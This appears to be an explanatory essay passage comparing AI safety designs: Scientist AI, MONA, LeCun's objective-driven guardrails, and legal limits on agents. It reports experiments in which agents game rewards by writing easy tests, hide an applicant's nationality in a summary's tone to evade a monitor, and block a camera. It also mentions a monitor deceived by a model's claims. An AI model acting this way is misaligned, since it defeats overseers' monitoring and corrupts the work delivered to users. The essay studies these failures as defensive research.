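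Today's language models learn in a very different way. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post from September 2026, suggests that they absorb goals from the people whose writing they imitate, and acquire more when developers reward them for completing tasks and pleasing raters. A fuller version of the design, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tries to avoid both:

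1. Software rewrites the training text to separate facts from things people said. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Only material such as measurements, proofs and the output of programs counts as fact.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to explain these records by estimating what is true. One possible explanation of the flat-Earth post is that the Earth is flat, and another is that its author was mistaken. A component called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.
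3. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of particular harms compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. Answering multiplies the odds by about ten, so a system barred from more than doubling them would withhold the answer.

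Rewriting the text might also lead to better monitors than Anthropic's, which accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. A Scientist AI used as a monitor would record that the agent *wrote* this and would have to estimate separately whether it was true, though its estimate could still be wrong.

The main safety rule, "consequence invariance", is that no training signal may depend on what happens after the system answers. A feed ranker that trains on the clicks it causes can improve its score by changing its readers. The Predictor trains on fixed data, so it can't improve its score by making the world easier to predict. It may still forecast the effects of its own answers.

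Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\times R$$

Suppose all the predictors that random starting values could produce are grouped by their error on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

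These two numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real values. *R* may be tiny because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that all fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. *C* may be modest because training never rewards harm. Both claims are plausible, but the proof assumes the limit on *C*. *R* also seems hard to measure for accurate predictors, since a network with random starting values is almost never accurate. And a single hidden goal inside the network might produce all the false judgements together, so they needn't be as rare as a long run of separate accidents. The paper considers this possibility and argues that the necessary pattern of errors would be rare whatever caused it.

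The safety case doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor. It also lists the requirements for rewriting the training text but gives no method for meeting them.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Excluding agents matters because they are easy to build from a good predictor, as Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that an agent could easily be built from Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal and have other software carry out the answers.

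In April 2026, Bengio went further in an interview with Wiblin. He said that he could have explained the idea better, because he had focused so much on predictors that aren't agents, while "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". He now wants to build an agent from the Predictor on purpose. For each possible action, it would ask how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal:

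$$a^{*}=\underset{a\in A}{\arg\max}\;P(\text{user's goal and safety goal}\mid a)$$

This is again an optimiser with a safeguard in its objective, like the coffee robot. Its one advantage over that robot would be that its designers could state the safeguard in plain English and use an honest predictor to judge each case. But, as with a language model's moral judgements, small errors matter much more once an optimiser searches for the highest-rated action.

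Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The safety case his team published in July doesn't contain that result. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to develop Scientist AI, describes agents as a direction of current research in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

LawZero is starting with a guardrail, a predictor that estimates whether another company's agent is about to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The quickest way to make a guardrail is to retrain an existing language model, but the resulting model loses the mathematical guarantees. That model was first trained to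 imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, accept that the system will be an agent and shorten its objective. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action partly by all the rewards that come later. MONA judges it by the immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

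$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_i+\text{approval}_i$$

The overseer can be a person or another AI, and must judge the agent's steps without seeing how the plan turns out. The agent can still take part in long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 point for code that passes them. If the tests are thorough, it gets 0.95 for the tests and 0.6 for the code, which passes 60% of them. If the tests are very easy, it still gets 0.95 for them, because they are correct, and it gets 1 for the code, which passes them all. Ordinary training rewards the total, so it favours easy tests, which bring 1.95 points instead of 1.55. MONA leaves the code's later score out of the reward for writing tests.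 Thorough and easy tests then both get 0.95, so the agent has no reason to make them easy.

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tried a task like this and two others:

| Task | Possible cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests | Cheated: high reward, poor code | Lower reward, better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Cheated: scored higher than an honest agent could | About the best honest score |
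| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Cheated when it planned far enough ahead | Pushed in one |

In the loan task, the agent that had learned to cheat summarised an application from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. It described this as a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. It then based its loan decision on the summary's tone. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing wrong.

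The method works only if approval is independent of results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring its decision. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone again, because the copy responded to it. This rules out an easy and obvious way to automate the overseer.

The experiments were small. Both language tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not a leading model even at the time. In the coding task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The results show that MONA can remove a particular incentive, but they are weak evidence about an agent that works for days.

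MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The agent still gains by influencing the overseer's opinion, so one that learns to make bad steps sound wise would earn approval in the same way as the question-answering system Karnofsky imagined. Developers could also remove the agent's short-sightedness by accident, as Krueger and his co-authors showed.

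Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They wrote this before agents started breaking into other companies' computers. They studied MONA early because an agent under ordinary training can learn to evade a monitor instead of learning to behave.

### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun's design, which he calls objective-driven AI, also works through the objective. He set out the architecture in 2022. A world model predicts what a sequence of actions would lead to, a set of cost functions scores the prediction, and a planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total:

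$$a^{*}=\underset{a\in A}{\arg\min}\;\big[C_{\text{task}}(M(a))+C_{\text{guard}}(M(a))\big]$$

Some of the penalties the machine minimises are built in, and it can't change them. Suppose a kitchen robot holding a knife can reach the chopping board in 2 seconds by swinging its arm past a person, or in 6 seconds by waiting for the person to move. If each second adds 1 to the penalty and the guardrail adds 100 for moving a blade quickly near somebody, the totals are 102 and 6, so the robot waits.

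LeCun's design answers Turner's doubt about whether a penalty used in training becomes part of what a machine aims for, because the guardrail is part of the calculation every time the machine makes a plan. Users can't remove the guardrail with clever wording, as they sometimes can with a language model's trained habits.

But the guardrail scores the outcome that the world model predicts, so if the model doesn't detect a child behind the table, the penalty for harming the child is zero. Somebody also has to write a penalty for everything that matters, because a rule about knives doesn't cover the locked door. If the guardrail is learned, Bengio's 2019 warning about optimising against a fixed judge also applies.

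LeCun wants a machine with built-in goals, and Bengio wants one with no goals. If Bengio builds his agent, however, the two machines would work similarly, because both would predict the results of actions and choose one that does the job without breaking a safety condition. LeCun's engineers would build that condition in, while Bengio's agent would rely on a predictor that had learned what the words in the condition mean.

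### Why customers prefer agents

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools even if the tools were safer. His economic argument was that a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, and this delay becomes a greater disadvantage as the software gets faster. He also argued that agents should be better at thinking, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

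A system can need far fewer tests if it chooses each one after seeing the last result. Suppose it has to find the melting point of an alloy, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It needs 999 tests if it has to fix all the temperatures in advance, but only ten if it can use each result to halve the remaining range.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the system that halves the range can choose only temperatures. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could design experiments like these without being an agent, and a person could approve all ten tests in a few minutes. Gwern's point about better thinking supports letting a system choose its next measurement, but it doesn't show that the system needs tools such as email. The economic point is harder to answer, because people would take much longer to approve every step of a task that has thousands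 of steps.

The products of 2026 mostly support Gwern's argument. Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool, can now phone a hairdresser. Replit sells a programming agent, and Bengio has changed his plans because customers want agents. Anthropic's decision to release the more usable version of Mythos 5, despite its slightly worse alignment results, is an even clearer case.

Bounded tools, such as the route engine that Google offers to developers of AI agents, are still used as parts of larger systems. Drexler was right that specialised services would remain useful. He also argued that competition would give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, but companies now sell general agents that decide which services to use and what to do with the answers.

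### Restricting agents by law

If buyers prefer agents, safer designs may not be widely adopted unless the law favours them. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system could have one or two of these, as AlphaFold does, but not all three. He proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, stricter safety requirements for riskier systems, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm their systems cause even if they weren't careless. More limited systems would be exempt, which would give developers a reason to build tools.

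Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $10 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. If the developer could pay for all of the damage, its expected loss would be $50 million a year, and the tool would be more profitable. But a company worth only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year and the agent is more profitable. Aguirre's plan therefore depends on the caps to prevent the largest disasters.

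Aguirre thinks governments could enforce caps on computing power because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but he thinks the political will is missing. A cap would also limit a system's capability only indirectly. It wouldn't check what the system can do or who approves its actions, and it would allow more capable systems every year as training methods improved.

### What the limits cost

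Limiting a system's options can't raise the best score it could get on the measure it was given, because every remaining option was already available. How much a lower score matters depends on the measure. In the loan experiment, decisions based on the applicant's cash flow were right 70% of the time, while those based on nationality were always right. MONA's agent gave up most of that extra accuracy, as the task required. In the coding experiment, MONA's agent earned less reward but wrote better programs, so the lost reward had no value to a user.

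The game of Go is different because its score is exact. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no overseer would have approved of it. Their experiments don't show how often this limitation would matter in science or engineering, where people most want ideas they wouldn't have thought of.

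LawZero says Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bengio expects it to reason better than current models because it looks for causes. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if that were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too busy competing to try a new method. In April he described a test that would compare small models of the same size, trained on the same data, using either the Scientist AI method or the current one.

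The design may have drawbacks besides reduced accuracy. The system will withhold some harmless answers. Under consequence invariance, developers also can't choose between versions by how well they did after release, which is an ordinary way to improve software. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so it would have to keep up with the leading companies' models. Training a model of that size from scratch would cost billions.

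The nearest measurement of how much guardrails inside a planner reduce its performance comes from the simulated feed ranker, which lost about 30% of its engagement when researchers penalised it for changing people's tastes. Separate services may lose nothing at their own tasks, as Stockfish and AlphaFold show. But a person has to spend time carrying the work from one service to the next, and saving that time is much of what customers pay an agent for.
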